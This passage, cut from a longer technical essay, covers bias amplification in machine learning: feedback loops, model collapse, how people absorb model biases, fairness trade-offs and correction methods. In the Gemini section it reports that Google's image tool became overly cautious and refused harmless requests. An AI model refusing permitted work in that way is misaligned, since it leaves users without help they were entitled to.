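With hard predictions, the share jumps to 85% in one round and then stays there, because people supply 35 nurses and the model supplies 50 in each round. If the model labelled 80% of each set, the share would be 94%, and without any human labels it would be 100%.

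Small errors in sampled labels can also build up, but only to a limit. Suppose each model overstates the share of nurses in its training set by 2 percentage points. The first model labels 72% of its photographs as nurses, which makes the next training set 71% nurses. The second model then gives 73%, and the next set has 71.5%. The training share approaches 72% and the model's output approaches 74%, which is 4 points above the original 70%.

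Taori and Hashimoto prove a general version of this limit. In their set-up, a first model learns from human labels only. Each later round adds m examples labelled by people and k labelled by the current model to the existing data, and a new model trains on everything. They call a training method uniformly faithful if, on average, the models' outputs stay within δ of their training data on the statistic being tracked, however the labels have shifted. If δ does not grow as the dataset grows, then

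total amplification ≤ ((m + k)/m) × δ

after any number of rounds. In the nurse example, m = k and δ = 2 points, so the limit is 4 points. If the model supplies 80% of the new labels, the limit is 5δ. Accurate sampling keeps δ small, but hard predictions may not.

The first experiment used artificial images, half of which showed dogs. Over 90 rounds, the share of dogs in the predictions rose by only 0.8 points when the model supplied 80% of the new labels, and by 0.3 points when it supplied half. Accuracy improved over the same period because the dataset was growing, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the drift.

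The second experiment used imSitu and tracked how often models predicted a woman in activities with a female majority. In the third, GPT-2 small completed sentences, and 80% of the new examples came from the model.

| Experiment | Human data | First model | Last model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women in imSitu, 80% model labels | 70% | 90% | 97% |
| Women in imSitu, 50% model labels | 70% | 90% | 95% |
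| Toxic texts, nucleus sampling | 23% | 14.5% | 14.5% |
| Toxic texts, beam search | 23% | 14.5% | 11.5% |
| Quotation marks per text, nucleus sampling | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Quotation marks per text, beam search | 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.7 |

The imSitu models started 20 points too high, so the bound soon exceeded 100% and gave no useful limit. After 16 rounds they predicted women almost every time. Predictions for activities with a male majority also became more male. An average over all activities could have hidden both changes.

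Beam search made toxic text, which was already rare, even rarer. Most people would welcome this, but the same process could remove a dialect or an unusual opinion. The number of quotation marks under beam search exceeded the predicted limit. This does not contradict the proof, because beam search does not meet the proof's condition and the researchers had estimated δ from the first model alone. When they deliberately overfitted the beam-search model, the final count fell from 5.7 to 0.8, but the texts were less coherent and the share memorised from the training data rose from 11% to 25%.

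All three experiments simulate feedback with existing datasets. They assume that people's own labels never change, that the model's share of new data is constant and that every output returns to the dataset. Real users choose which outputs to post, and their choices could strengthen or weaken the effect.

### Losing rare cases

Sampling keeps the average share stable, but a single run can lose a rare answer by chance. If 1% of cases belong to some class and a model draws 100 new examples, there is a 37% chance that none of them belong to it. A model trained only on those examples may never produce the class again. The limit that Taori and Hashimoto proved does not rule this out, because its denominator contains m, which is zero when people add no new data.

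Researchers call this progressive loss of rare cases, and the decline in quality that comes with it, model collapse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes it as inevitable when models train only on synthetic data. Whether the old data stay in the training set makes a large difference. Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, compare the two cases for a bell curve that a program repeatedly fits to its own samples. If new samples replace the old ones, the spread shrinks to zero. If all the samples accumulate, the expected variance settles at a fraction

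sin(π/√n) / (π/√n)

of the original, where n is the number of samples per round. With n = 200, that is about 99%.

Filtering can undo this protection. Qiao and colleagues prove that if each round keeps only the samples closest to a fixed target, the variance shrinks to zero even when the data accumulate. For example, a hospital that checked artificial patient records against those of its own patients might reject realistic records of people it rarely treats. Each record it kept would look sound, but the collection would become less varied.

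Several 2026 papers examine how much real data a training loop needs. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) found that a generator trained on artificial data stayed stable when 90% of each round's data was fresh. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) concludes that small fixed shares of real data are not enough and that more is needed than earlier work implied. The safe percentage depends on the model, the number of examples and what counts as a loss. Avoiding collapse is also a lower bar than improvement, and *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) shows that accumulating data does not make models better from round to round.

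The real data may also be skewed. *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026) analyses a loop in which each round adds real data whose bias gradually fades. The models approach the true distribution, but the rate at which the bias fades limits how quickly they do so. Fresh data with a permanent skew would keep reintroducing it.

A class can also keep its numbers while losing its most typical members, and an evaluator who only counts the class will miss the loss. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) trained image generators for six rounds on sets of 128 examples of clothes and accessories. Each set mixed real pictures with the previous generator's output, to which the researchers could add noise. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the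 images as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. The noise had pushed other items into the "bag" class while scattering the real-looking bags. In one test, the risk of losing more than half of the typical bags dropped below 20% when somewhere between 72 and 112 of the pictures in each set were real (56% to 88%).

Differences between groups can change before general quality visibly declines. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) repeatedly trained a small language model on biographies it had written. In some runs the model continued the opening words of real biographies, and in others it wrote new ones after seeing three real examples. They then measured how well it recognised people's occupations. Their gender gap is the average squared difference between men and women across 28 occupations, so it measures unequal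 errors rather than departure from a base rate. They also tested the model's general knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25%.

| Training round | Gender gap, continued openings | MMLU | Gender gap, new biographies | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human biographies only | 13.2 | 42.1 | 13.2 | 42.1 |
| 1 | 15.8 | 42.0 | 16.4 | 40.6 |
| 2 | 15.4 | 39.5 | 18.8 | 38.8 |
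| 3 | 15.9 | 35.5 | 15.6 | 29.2 |
| 4 | 20.4 | 33.8 | 13.9 | 26.9 |
| 5 | 19.4 | 32.1 | 13.5 | 24.6 |

In the first round the gap grew in both kinds of run, while MMLU scores hardly changed. This supports the claim that unfairness can rise before the usual warning signs appear. The gap did not keep growing in the runs with new biographies, however. It returned almost to its starting point, by which time the model was doing no better than guessing on MMLU. Proskurina and colleagues also report that perplexity, a measure of how hard text is to predict, kept improving. But they calculated it on each round's own training text, so the improvement could just mean that the text had become more predictable.

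### People who learn from the model

People can also carry a skew back into the data. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed 50 people arrays of 12 faces for half a second each and asked whether the faces in each array were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half the arrays were more sad, but participants chose "more sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on their 5,000 answers chose it 65% of the time.

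The researchers then varied how closely the training labels matched the faces, while keeping the excess of "more sad" labels at 3 percentage points:

| Training labels | Excess in the labels | Excess in the network's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, with 3% switched | 3 points | 3 points |
| Participants' answers | 3 points | 15 points |
| Random, with slightly more "sad" | 3 points | 50 points |

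When the faces gave no information about the labels, the network always chose the more common label, as the best classifier would.

Another 50 people then did the task with the trained network. In each trial they gave their own answer, saw the network's and could change their mind. When the network disagreed, they switched 33% of the time. Their first answers, which they gave before seeing the network's, also shifted. They chose "more sad" 49.9% of the time before working with the network and 56.3% while working with it, rising to 61.4% by the last of six blocks.

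Nothing comparable happened when people learned from other people. Participants who saw human answers chose "more sad" 51.5% of the time, against 50.6% beforehand, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both the answers and their supposed source mattered. Participants ended up choosing "more sad" 55.3% of the time when they saw the network's answers but believed they came from a person, and 54.6% when they saw human answers but believed they came from an AI.

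Glickman and Sharot found smaller effects in other experiments. When people estimated what share of the dots on a screen were moving right, an algorithm that overstated the share by about 25 points raised their average overestimate from 0.6 to 2.7 points. People underestimated how much the biased algorithm had affected them. An accurate algorithm made people more accurate.

In the test closest to everyday use, participants saw Stable Diffusion images of financial managers, 85% of which showed white men. They picked a white man as the most likely financial manager in 32.4% of trials before seeing the images and 38.2% afterwards. In a control group that saw abstract patterns instead, the figure went from 28.4% to 27.3%.

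These experiments show each step of a feedback loop, but the researchers did not run the loop for several rounds. They never trained a second network on the answers of people whom the first had influenced. They also did not establish how long the effect lasts. They repeated the dots and Stable Diffusion experiments and got similar results, but these were not independent replications.

*Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025) reports four related experiments from a different laboratory. In these, 782 people chose character traits for strangers' faces, first alone and then with what they believed was AI advice. Stereotyped advice increased the gender stereotyping in their choices, and advice that contradicted the stereotypes reversed it, though stereotyped advice had a stronger effect. However, participants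 could see the advice as they chose, so some may have just followed it. The faces experiment that used a network is better evidence of learning because it measured people's answers before they saw the network's.

Collins (2025), in *Why I don’t trust most human-AI interaction experimental research*, criticises the field for small samples, flexible analysis and a lack of preregistration (committing to an analysis before seeing the results). Fewer than 10% of the papers Collins had read made their data openly available. Collins does not single out Glickman and Sharot, but the criticism is a reason to want an independent, preregistered replication of their work, especially of the Stable Diffusion result, where the difference between the groups had a p-value of 0.02.

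### Evidence from deployed systems

There is much less evidence from systems in real use. Taori and Hashimoto note that developers of machine translation and speech recognition have already found earlier models' output in their training data. This shows that the first step of the loop happens in practice, but not how much the loop amplifies a skew.

A case study also found that clinicians' decisions changed after they repeatedly saw an AI model's predictions. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* cites it alongside a laboratory study in which people kept making a biased AI's mistakes after the AI was gone. Because the case study covers only one group of clinicians, their decisions could have changed for other reasons. The laboratory study isolates the AI's influence, but it used simulated medical diagnoses instead of real work like the clinicians'.

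Recommender systems, which choose what people see online, have been studied far more, but with no clear answer. Thorburn's *From Filter Bubbles, Echo Chambers, and Rabbit Holes to Feedback Loops* describes the evidence that these systems trap people in narrow selections of content as "mixed", partly because researchers define the problem differently. In *Impact Assessment of Human-Algorithm Feedback Loops*, Matias and Wright (2022) conclude that nobody can yet reliably predict how people and adaptive algorithms will affect each other, in predictive policing or elsewhere.

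An operator can detect the effect more easily by recording whether each label came from a model, a person who had seen the model's answer, or a person who had not. The operator can also have people judge a random sample of cases without the model. If the common answer becomes more frequent only in the cases judged with the model's help, the model is the likely cause. If it becomes more frequent in both sets of cases, the population may have changed, or people may have kept the model's bias when judging alone, as they did with the faces. Telling these two explanations apart requires some judgements from people who have never worked with the model.

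## Deciding whether the skew is a defect

An evaluator can know how large a gap is, what caused it and whom it harms, and still not know whether the developer should have avoided it. Some gaps result from predicting as well as the evidence allows, while others are mistakes. People also disagree about whether a model should aim to match the base rate at all.

### The accuracy defence

The usual argument for leaving a gap alone rests on a simple calculation, which the Netflix researcher Steck (2018) sets out in *Calibrated Recommendations*. Suppose 70% of cases are "yes" and 30% are "no", and a model has no other information. Always answering "yes" is right 70% of the time. Answering "yes" at random in 70% of cases matches the base rate but is right only

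0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58

or 58% of the time. Each answer that the model switches from "yes" to "no" trades a 70% chance of being right for a 30% chance. Every percentage point of the gap therefore costs 0.4 points of accuracy to close, and the whole gap of 30 points costs 12.

How much accuracy is lost by closing the gap depends on the base rate. If the split is 51 to 49, always giving the majority answer creates a gap of 49 points, but closing it lowers accuracy by less than 1 point. If the split is 95 to 5, the gap is only 5 points, but closing it lowers accuracy by 4.5 points. A developer who defends a gap on grounds of accuracy should say how much accuracy would be lost by closing it, because near an even split a huge gap may add almost no accuracy.

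Leino and colleagues call this kind of amplification "unavoidable", meaning that any attempt to reduce it makes the predictions less accurate. They prove this only for the best possible classifier. In their own experiments, removing weak features from the prostate classifier shrank its gap and made it more accurate. A developer who defends a gap by saying that the classes were hard to separate therefore also has to show that the gap is about as large as a well-trained model would have on the same evidence. Even then, better measurements may make the gap avoidable.

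The calculation also treats all mistakes as equally bad. Suppose a doctor has to decide whether to order a follow-up examination for a patient whose probability of disease is q. Missing the disease does harm M, and an unnecessary examination does harm U. The examination is worthwhile when q × M is greater than (1 − q) × U, which means when

q > U/(U + M)

If missing a disease is four times as harmful as ordering an unnecessary examination, the threshold for ordering one is a 20% chance of disease. For a patient with a 30% chance, "no disease" is the most accurate answer, but ordering the examination is the better decision. Accuracy justifies a gap between a model's outputs and the base rates only when the two kinds of mistake are about equally harmful.

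### Perfect predictions and best guesses

Wang and Russakovsky seem to contradict all this when they write that bias amplification is "not at odds with accuracy". Their reason is that a model with no errors reproduces the true rates exactly. Both claims are correct, because one is about perfect prediction and the other about the best prediction under uncertainty. For a 70% majority, using the idealised bell-curve model for the middle row:

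| Evidence about each case | Most accurate model answers "yes" | Correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% of the time | 70% | 30 points |
| Partial (classes one standard deviation apart) | 83% | 75% | 13 points |
| Complete | 70% | 100% | 0 |

The gap closes and accuracy rises from the top of the table to the bottom, as Wang and Russakovsky suggest, but closing the gap within a single row lowers accuracy, as Leino and colleagues prove.

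How far down the table a developer can get depends on the task. Wang and Russakovsky point out that two images with identical pixels have the same correct label, so a better network could in principle predict it. Two defendants with identical records may behave differently after release, and no model can use those records to distinguish them. Amplification in an image classifier is therefore usually a sign that the model has missed something visible, while in risk prediction some amplification may remain however good the model is.

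They also argue that some mistakes are worse than others even when they count equally towards accuracy. For example, wrongly labelling women as cooking has a more negative connotation than wrongly labelling men as cooking, because it repeats an existing stereotype. If they are right, a developer choosing between two equally accurate models should prefer the one that amplifies less. Developers often have this choice because amplification varies between training runs.

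Neither side's argument applies directly to generated content, which has no true answers and therefore no perfect model whose rates could serve as the standard. Anyone who chooses a reference has to defend that choice separately.

### When matching the base rate is the wrong aim

Even where true answers exist, the resulting rates may be unjust. Wang and Russakovsky raise this objection to their own measure, noting that a model with no amplification still perpetuates any past discrimination that its data reflect.

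Wang and Russakovsky illustrate the problem with COMPAS risk scores. Between two racial groups, they found almost no group-to-label amplification at nearly every threshold, but a large difference in false positive rates at every realistic threshold. The low amplification is also evidence against Cofone and Khern-am-nuai's suggestion that COMPAS itself probably enlarges disparities, although the two studies used different measures and reference data. Wang and Russakovsky add that treating risk as a fixed trait overlooks the possibility of reducing it.

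Two common fairness criteria set other aims. Demographic parity requires a model to give a favourable prediction to the same share of each group. Equalised odds requires the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate in each group. Suppose 60 of 100 applicants in group A can do a job, but only 30 of 100 in group B. Three screening models each judge 80% of the applicants in each group correctly:

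| Model | Passed in A | Passed in B | Capable applicants passed (A, B) | Other applicants passed (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the base rates | 60 | 30 | 83%, 67% | 25%, 14% |
| Satisfies equalised odds | 56 | 38 | 80%, 80% | 20%, 20% |
| Satisfies demographic parity | 44 | 44 | 70%, 90% | 5%, 24% |

Each model meets one standard and fails the other two, and accuracy is not enough to choose between them. The first model has no amplification, but it is more likely to reject a capable applicant from group B than one from group A. The third passes equal numbers from both groups but rejects 18 capable applicants from group A and 3 from group B.

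Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024) prove in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds* that this conflict extends beyond such examples. Base rate tracking means that the average prediction minus the base rate is the same in every group. For two groups, this is equivalent to a score of zero on the measure used for exam scoring, which compares that difference across the groups.

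The proof is short. Let μ be a group's base rate, f₊ its false positive rate and f₋ its false negative rate, the share of actual positives that the model misses. The surplus of positive predictions is then

f₊(1 − μ) − f₋μ = f₊ − μ(f₊ + f₋)

In the second model, both error rates are 20%. The surplus is 0.20 − 0.60 × 0.40 = −0.04 in group A and 0.20 − 0.30 × 0.40 = +0.08 in group B, which matches the 56 and 38 applicants in the table. When both groups have the same error rates, their surpluses are equal only if their base rates are equal or the model makes no errors.

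By the same formula, when both groups have the same error rates, the predicted gap between them is the true gap multiplied by 1 − f₊ − f₋, here 30 × 0.6 = 18 points, so it can never be larger than the true gap. A model that widens the true gap therefore violates base rate tracking, equalised odds and demographic parity. People who disagree about which criterion is right can still agree that this kind of association amplification is unfair.

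The remaining defence of the skew is that it can make the model more accurate. If a screening model's only information about the applicants were their group, the most accurate rule would be to pass everyone in group A and reject everyone in group B. That rule would be right for 130 of the 200 applicants (65%), but it would reject all 30 capable people in group B because of their group. An employer who finds that unacceptable does not think accuracy excuses every gap.

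According to *Reevaluating COMPAS*, Eva argued in 2022 that base rate tracking is at least a necessary condition for fairness. Stewart and colleagues describe its rationale as treating groups differently only to the extent that they are relevantly different. But a model can satisfy base rate tracking even when its overall rates are wrong. In one of their examples, the base rates are 2/3 and 1/3 and the average scores are 5/6 and 1/2. The model passes because the gap between the groups is 1/3 in both cases, even though it overstates each group's rate by 1/6.

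The theorem shows that someone has to give up a criterion, but not which one. The choice depends largely on what the base rate measures. If "capable" means that applicants did well in a fair trial of the work, there is a strong justification for matching the rates. If it means that previous managers hired them, the model may be reproducing the managers' prejudices by matching the rates.

### One case or a whole set

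Whether a gap matters also depends on whether people use the answers one at a time or together. A patient needs the best judgement about one case, but someone who asks for ten film suggestions needs a good list, and the list can be poor if every suggestion follows the same best guess.

Steck applied the 70% calculation to this situation. If a user has watched 70 romances and 30 action films and the recommender knows nothing else, the most accurate list of ten is all romances. Knowing which films are popular may not change this. In a large public collection of film ratings, Steck found that the most popular film in a genre was about 2.1 times as likely to be watched as the tenth. The user is 0.7/0.3 = 2.33 times as likely to choose a romance as an action film, so even the tenth most popular romance is more likely to be watched than the most popular action film.

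Steck's alternative is a calibrated list, one whose mix of genres matches the user's history. This is the overall match to a base rate, applied to one person's taste. To produce it, a program reorders the recommender's suggestions, giving a weight λ to matching the history and 1 − λ to the original scores. Steck tested this by hiding some of the films that users had watched. Recall is the share of hidden films that appeared in the list, and the mismatch measures how far the list's genres were from the history, with 0 for a perfect match:

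| Weight λ | Recall, top 10 | Mismatch, top 10 | Recall, top 50 | Mismatch, top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.209 | 0.677 | 0.464 | 0.185 |
| 0.5 | 0.199 | 0.274 | 0.464 | 0.141 |
| 0.8 | 0.170 | 0.128 | 0.463 | 0.092 |
| 0.99 | 0.090 | 0.054 | 0.417 | 0.009 |

With a weight of 0.5, the mismatch in the top ten fell by 60% and recall fell by only 5%. With a weight of 0.99, recall fell by more than half. Longer lists lost much less recall because they have room for minor interests.

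Peng, Raghavan and colleagues (2023), in *Reconciling the accuracy-diversity trade-off in recommendations*, reply that the apparent loss comes partly from counting correct suggestions, a measure that suits a user who will watch every film on the list. Most people choose one film for the evening, so the list should be judged by its best option. Suppose the user is in the mood for romance with a probability of 70% and for action with 30%, and the values of films within a genre follow an exponential distribution, where very good films are rare. Adding a k-th film from a genre then raises the expected value of that genre's best film by 1/k of an average film's value. Weighted by the probability of each mood, the seventh romance adds 0.7/7 = 0.1, and the third action film adds 0.3/3 = 0.1. An eighth romance would add less than 0.09. The best list of ten therefore has seven romances and three action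 films, which is the calibrated mix.

But the match with the user's history depends on that assumption about values. If the values are spread evenly between a minimum and a maximum, the best mix for a long list is about 60 to 40. If a few films are far better than the rest, the best mix can be 84 to 16, because one more romance might be the outstanding one. If films come in only a few grades of quality, the best mix approaches an even split. Peng and colleagues' model is deliberately simple, but it shows that a list can depart from the user's past proportions without being defective.

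The order of the list matters too. Seven romances followed by three action films have the right proportions, but a user who looks only at the first five titles sees no action films. In *Calibrated Recommendations for Users with Decaying Attention*, Kleinberg, Ryu and Tardos (2023) criticise the assumption that users consider every item equally, and extend calibration to lists whose later items get less attention.

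There is little evidence about what users prefer. Corrêa da Silva and Jannach (2025) reviewed 53 papers in *Calibrated Recommendations*, a survey with the same title as Steck's paper, and found only five that involved people. One of the five was a field test that promoted less popular items without reducing the click rate. This is encouraging, but the test matched the popularity of items rather than their genres and could not show long-term effects. Corrêa da Silva and Jannach also warn that old preferences may no longer be relevant. Similarly, Steck acknowledges that a list which mirrors a user's past may keep the user from discovering anything new, and suggests mixing in other genres.

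### Gemini and the risk of overshooting

Even when a base rate is rejected as skewed, not every departure from it is an improvement. In February 2024, Google stopped its Gemini assistant from generating images of people, about three weeks after introducing the feature. Morris (2024), in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*, reported that critics including Elon Musk had called the company "woke". According to Gizmodo (2024), the images that caused outrage included Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and the tool appeared to refuse requests for images of white people.

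Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the tool to show a range of people, since users all over the world might ask for football players or someone walking a dog. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become too cautious and refused harmless requests.

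A request for a dog walker leaves the person's ethnicity open, so Google could reasonably choose a varied target. A request for a German soldier in 1943 largely determines it, and so does a request for "a white veterinarian with a dog", one of Raghavan's examples. In the historical cases, the tool gave the common answer too rarely, which makes the gap negative. Raghavan describes the kind of mistake that occurred but not how often it occurred.

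A 2025 White House executive order describes an unnamed model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, and blames training that put diversity ahead of accuracy. TechRepublic's *Trump Exec Order Mandates No 'Woke' AI in Government* connects this passage with Gemini. The order faults the aim of diversity itself. Raghavan defends that aim but blames its use where it did not belong, so on his account the fix is to make the target depend on the request.

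Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, see Gemini's images as one symptom of a wider failure to distinguish justified differences between groups from prejudice. They divide tests of bias into three kinds: descriptive tests are about facts, normative tests are about values, and correlation tests measure associations without specifying whether the output should show the world as it is or as it should be. Comparing the jobs a model generates for men and women with real employment rates is a correlation test. A high amplification score on this test is a reason to investigate, but someone still has to decide whether the output was supposed to match the real rates.

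### Questions that lead to a verdict

An evaluator can work through four questions:

1. Do people act on each answer separately, or use many answers together?
2. Does each case have a true answer, and how close could a good model get to it with the available evidence?
3. Where do the reference rates come from, and would matching them be a good result here?
4. Who bears the extra mistakes, and how serious are they?

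Some evidence supports settling whether group differences matter before deciding what to do about them, although it concerns models rather than human evaluators. In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked ten language models questions in which treating groups differently was sometimes justified. In 28 of 40 comparisons, the models recognised more of those cases when they had to judge whether different treatment was justified before answering than they did with any other method. However, giving a model the correct first judgement did not always improve its final answer.

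Doctors act on each diabetes test result separately, and each patient has a true answer that the measurements only partly reveal. In the diabetes data that Leino and colleagues used, the classifier's gap was no larger than their formula gives for the best possible classifier, so it is not a sign of poor training. The fourth question changes the conclusion. In the idealised model behind the formula, the most accurate rule finds only half of the patients with diabetes. If missing a case is four times as harmful as an unnecessary follow-up, the better threshold is 20%, which finds 89% of them. That rule flags 65% of all patients, although only about a third have the disease. Finding the additional cases justifies this large surplus, even though the more accurate rule has a small gap.

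A hiring screen also judges individuals, but the employer usually decides in advance how many to interview. If there is room for 5% of applicants, the screen will pass 5% however many are capable, so comparing its pass rate with the overall base rate means little, and the evaluator should compare groups instead. If the gap between the groups' pass rates is wider than the gap in capability, the screen fails all three fairness criteria, and the employer should treat that as a defect unless there is a very strong reason not to. If the gaps match, whether the skew is a defect depends on the labels. When the labels are past hiring decisions, a score of zero shows only that the screen repeats those decisions. Corrêa da Silva and Jannach similarly note that calibration may reduce or maintain an existing bias on platforms that recommend candidates to companies. An evaluator with such labels needs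 better evidence of who can do the job, as well as the rate at which the screen rejects capable people in each group.

The accuracy defence usually doesn't apply to a persona generator, because an invented nurse has no true gender to predict. If a researcher uses 1,000 personas to simulate a survey, the personas should have the same spread as the population, and giving nearly all of them the most typical answer is a defect. It is also a defect to replace the real majority with a different one, as language models did for some occupations. If a publisher wants illustrations for a careers book, an even mix (Kay's balanced model) may be a better target than the current workforce (the reality model). A writer who needs one character can accept a typical one, but the company that runs the generator has to consider all requests together, because a thousand writers who each ask for one nurse will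 receive a thousand nurses in total. The company also has to let a request override the target, so that a user who asks for a male nurse or the crew of a Viking ship gets what the request describes.

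## Correcting the skew and what it costs

The easiest corrections change only how a program turns a model's scores into answers. More demanding ones process a whole batch of cases together, retrain the model or need thousands of human answers. All of them push the outputs towards a reference distribution, so the developer should choose that distribution first.

### Moving the threshold

Wang and Russakovsky choose a threshold in four steps:

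1. Take the expected share of "yes" answers, p, from the training labels.
2. Run the model on N validation cases, which it did not see in training.
3. Rank these cases by score and set the threshold so that the top N × p get a "yes".
4. Use the same threshold for new cases.

If p = 0.70 and there are 1,000 loan applicants, the threshold goes just below the 700th highest score. The validation cases don't need labels, as long as they come from the population that p describes.

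On COCO, Zhao and colleagues' model predicted "man" for 75.6% of the images, but only 71.2% showed men. When Wang and Russakovsky matched the predicted share to the actual share, the 2017 amplification measure fell from 0.040 to 0.001 on the test images. The algorithm Zhao and colleagues designed to reduce amplification lowered it only to 0.021.

This simple change was enough because the 2017 measure averages the rise in the majority gender's share of each object, and most COCO objects have a male majority. A model that predicts "man" 4.4 percentage points too often will raise most of those shares, which can produce an average of about 0.040 without any special link between men and particular objects. Individual objects can still be skewed when the average is near zero. Men's share of the predicted ovens was already 10 points too low, and a higher threshold for "man" cannot raise it.

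The effect on individual errors is easiest to see in the idealised loan model, where 70% of applicants repay and the two classes are one standard deviation apart:

| Rule | Predicted to repay | Defaulters who get a loan | Repayers who are refused | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate threshold | 83% | 19.1% | 6.2% | 75% |
| Threshold that matches the base rate | 70% | 13.5% | 13.5% | 73% |
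| Threshold that treats both outcomes as equally common | 58% | 9.3% | 21.6% | 69% |

Matching the base rate changes the model's decision for about 13 in every 100 applicants. Roughly 6 are defaulters it now correctly refuses, and 7 are reliable borrowers it now wrongly refuses. The total number of mistakes hardly changes, but more than twice as many reliable borrowers are refused as before.

The method also works only if scores differ between cases. If a loan model gives 83 applicants the same probability of 80%, no threshold would refuse exactly 13 of them.

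### Adjusting the scores to a new base rate

Moving a threshold doesn't change the model's probabilities, which sometimes reflect the wrong base rate. Medical researchers, for example, often train a model on equal numbers of sick and healthy people, even though few people in the population are sick.

Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, derive a correction from Bayes' theorem. Let q be the model's probability for a case and π the share of positive cases in the training data. In terms of odds (a probability divided by one minus itself), the theorem gives

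q/(1 − q) = L × π/(1 − π)

where L is how many times as likely the case's measurements are among positive cases as among negative ones. If only the mix of sick and healthy people changes, L stays the same. With a new base rate π′, the corrected probability q′ therefore satisfies

q′/(1 − q′) = L × π′/(1 − π′)

Dividing the second equation by the first removes L:

new odds = old odds × [π′/(1 − π′)] / [π/(1 − π)]

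Suppose a model was trained on data in which 50% of people were sick, is now used on a population in which 10% are, and gives a patient a score of 0.60. The odds for that score are 0.60/0.40 = 1.5. The base rate odds have fallen from 1 to 0.10/0.90 = 1/9, so the corrected odds are 1.5/9 = 0.167, which is a probability of 0.167/1.167, or about 0.14. After this correction, a patient needs an original score above 0.90 to pass a threshold of 0.5.

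This correction makes the probabilities right, but the hard predictions can still be far from the base rate. If the two classes are again one standard deviation apart and 10% of people are sick, the uncorrected model classifies 35% as sick and the corrected model fewer than 1%. Accuracy rises from 69% to 90%, but classifying everyone as healthy would also be right 90% of the time. The average of the corrected probabilities is exactly 10%, so it is the better estimate of how common the disease is. Finding the sick people requires a lower threshold, based on the harm of missing them.

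When nobody knows the new base rate, Saerens and colleagues estimate it from the scores with an algorithm known as expectation–maximisation, or EM:

1. Start with the base rate in the training data.
2. Adjust every new case's score to the current estimate.
3. Average the adjusted scores and make the result the new estimate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

Suppose a model trained on data with a 50% base rate gives 30% of new cases a score of 0.8 and the rest 0.2. The average score is 38%. Adjusting the scores for a 38% base rate lowers their average to 31%. Repeating the adjustment with 31% gives 26%, and the estimates eventually settle at about 17%. The adjusted count, which uses error rates to correct the number of flagged cases, gives the same answer here: (0.30 − 0.20)/(0.80 − 0.20) = 0.17.

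The researchers tested the procedure on three medical datasets. They trained neural networks on 50 cases from each class, then applied them to data in which the rarer class made up 20%:

| Data | Base rate estimated by EM | Accuracy without adjustment | Accuracy with the EM estimate | Accuracy with the true base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 24.8% | 67.4% | 76.3% | 78.3% |
| Breast cancer | 18.0% | 91.3% | 92.0% | 92.6% |
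| Liver disorders | 24.6% | 68.0% | 75.7% | 79.1% |

Adjustment helped in every case. However, always giving the common answer would have been right 80% of the time, which is higher than every accuracy figure for diabetes and liver disorders. Much of the gain for those two conditions probably came from giving the common answer more often, so the base rate estimates, which were within 5 percentage points of the truth, are the more useful result.

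Adjusting when the base rate has not changed can slightly reduce accuracy, which fell from 87.0% to 86.9% in a trial on artificial data. Saerens and colleagues therefore recommend first testing whether the new base rate fits the scores significantly better than the old one. In their experiments, the result was significant in all ten runs at every changed base rate and in none of the ten runs at the unchanged one. The adjustment still assumes that sick people look the same in both populations, and it needs reasonably accurate initial probabilities.

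### Building the adjustment into training

*Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment* (Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues, 2020) applies the same idea to models with many classes, some very rare. A logit is the raw score a network gives a class before converting scores to probabilities. The method subtracts τ × ln π from each logit, where π is now the class's share of the training data and τ is a setting, often 1. With τ = 1 and two classes with shares of 70% and 30%, this raises the rarer class by ln(7/3) = 0.85 relative to the more common one, which cancels the 7-to-3 odds in the data.

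The training version adds τ × ln π to the logits in the loss function and leaves the term out when the network is in use, so the network has to learn a larger margin for rare classes. For simple models, the two versions lead to the same predictions, but a neural network may reach a different solution with each.

Logit adjustment aims to minimize the balanced error, which is the average of the error rates in each class, rather than to match the base rate. It in effect assumes that all classes are equally common. In the last row of the loan table, this leads the model to predict repayment for 58% of applicants instead of 70%. A wildlife survey that must not miss rare species might accept overcounting them, but a bank that wants the right total should not accept overcounting defaults. *Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022) points out that a developer can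 replace the equal base rates with any others, and that the correction is unbiased only if the model is calibrated on its training distribution.

Neural networks' probabilities are often poorly calibrated, so Menon and colleagues suggest calibrating them first or tuning τ. But when the correction is applied during training, only τ = 1 guarantees that the method aims at the lowest balanced error, according to *Improved Balanced Classification with Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions* (2025). *Prior2Posterior* (2024) instead replaces the class shares in the training data with the model's own average probabilities, since a network may not have learned those shares exactly. This raised accuracy by 0.2 to 1.7 points in twelve comparisons on two image collections.

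A more familiar remedy gives rare examples more weight in training. It can fail in large networks, because once a network fits every training example perfectly, the extra weight no longer affects the solution.

### Constraints on a whole collection

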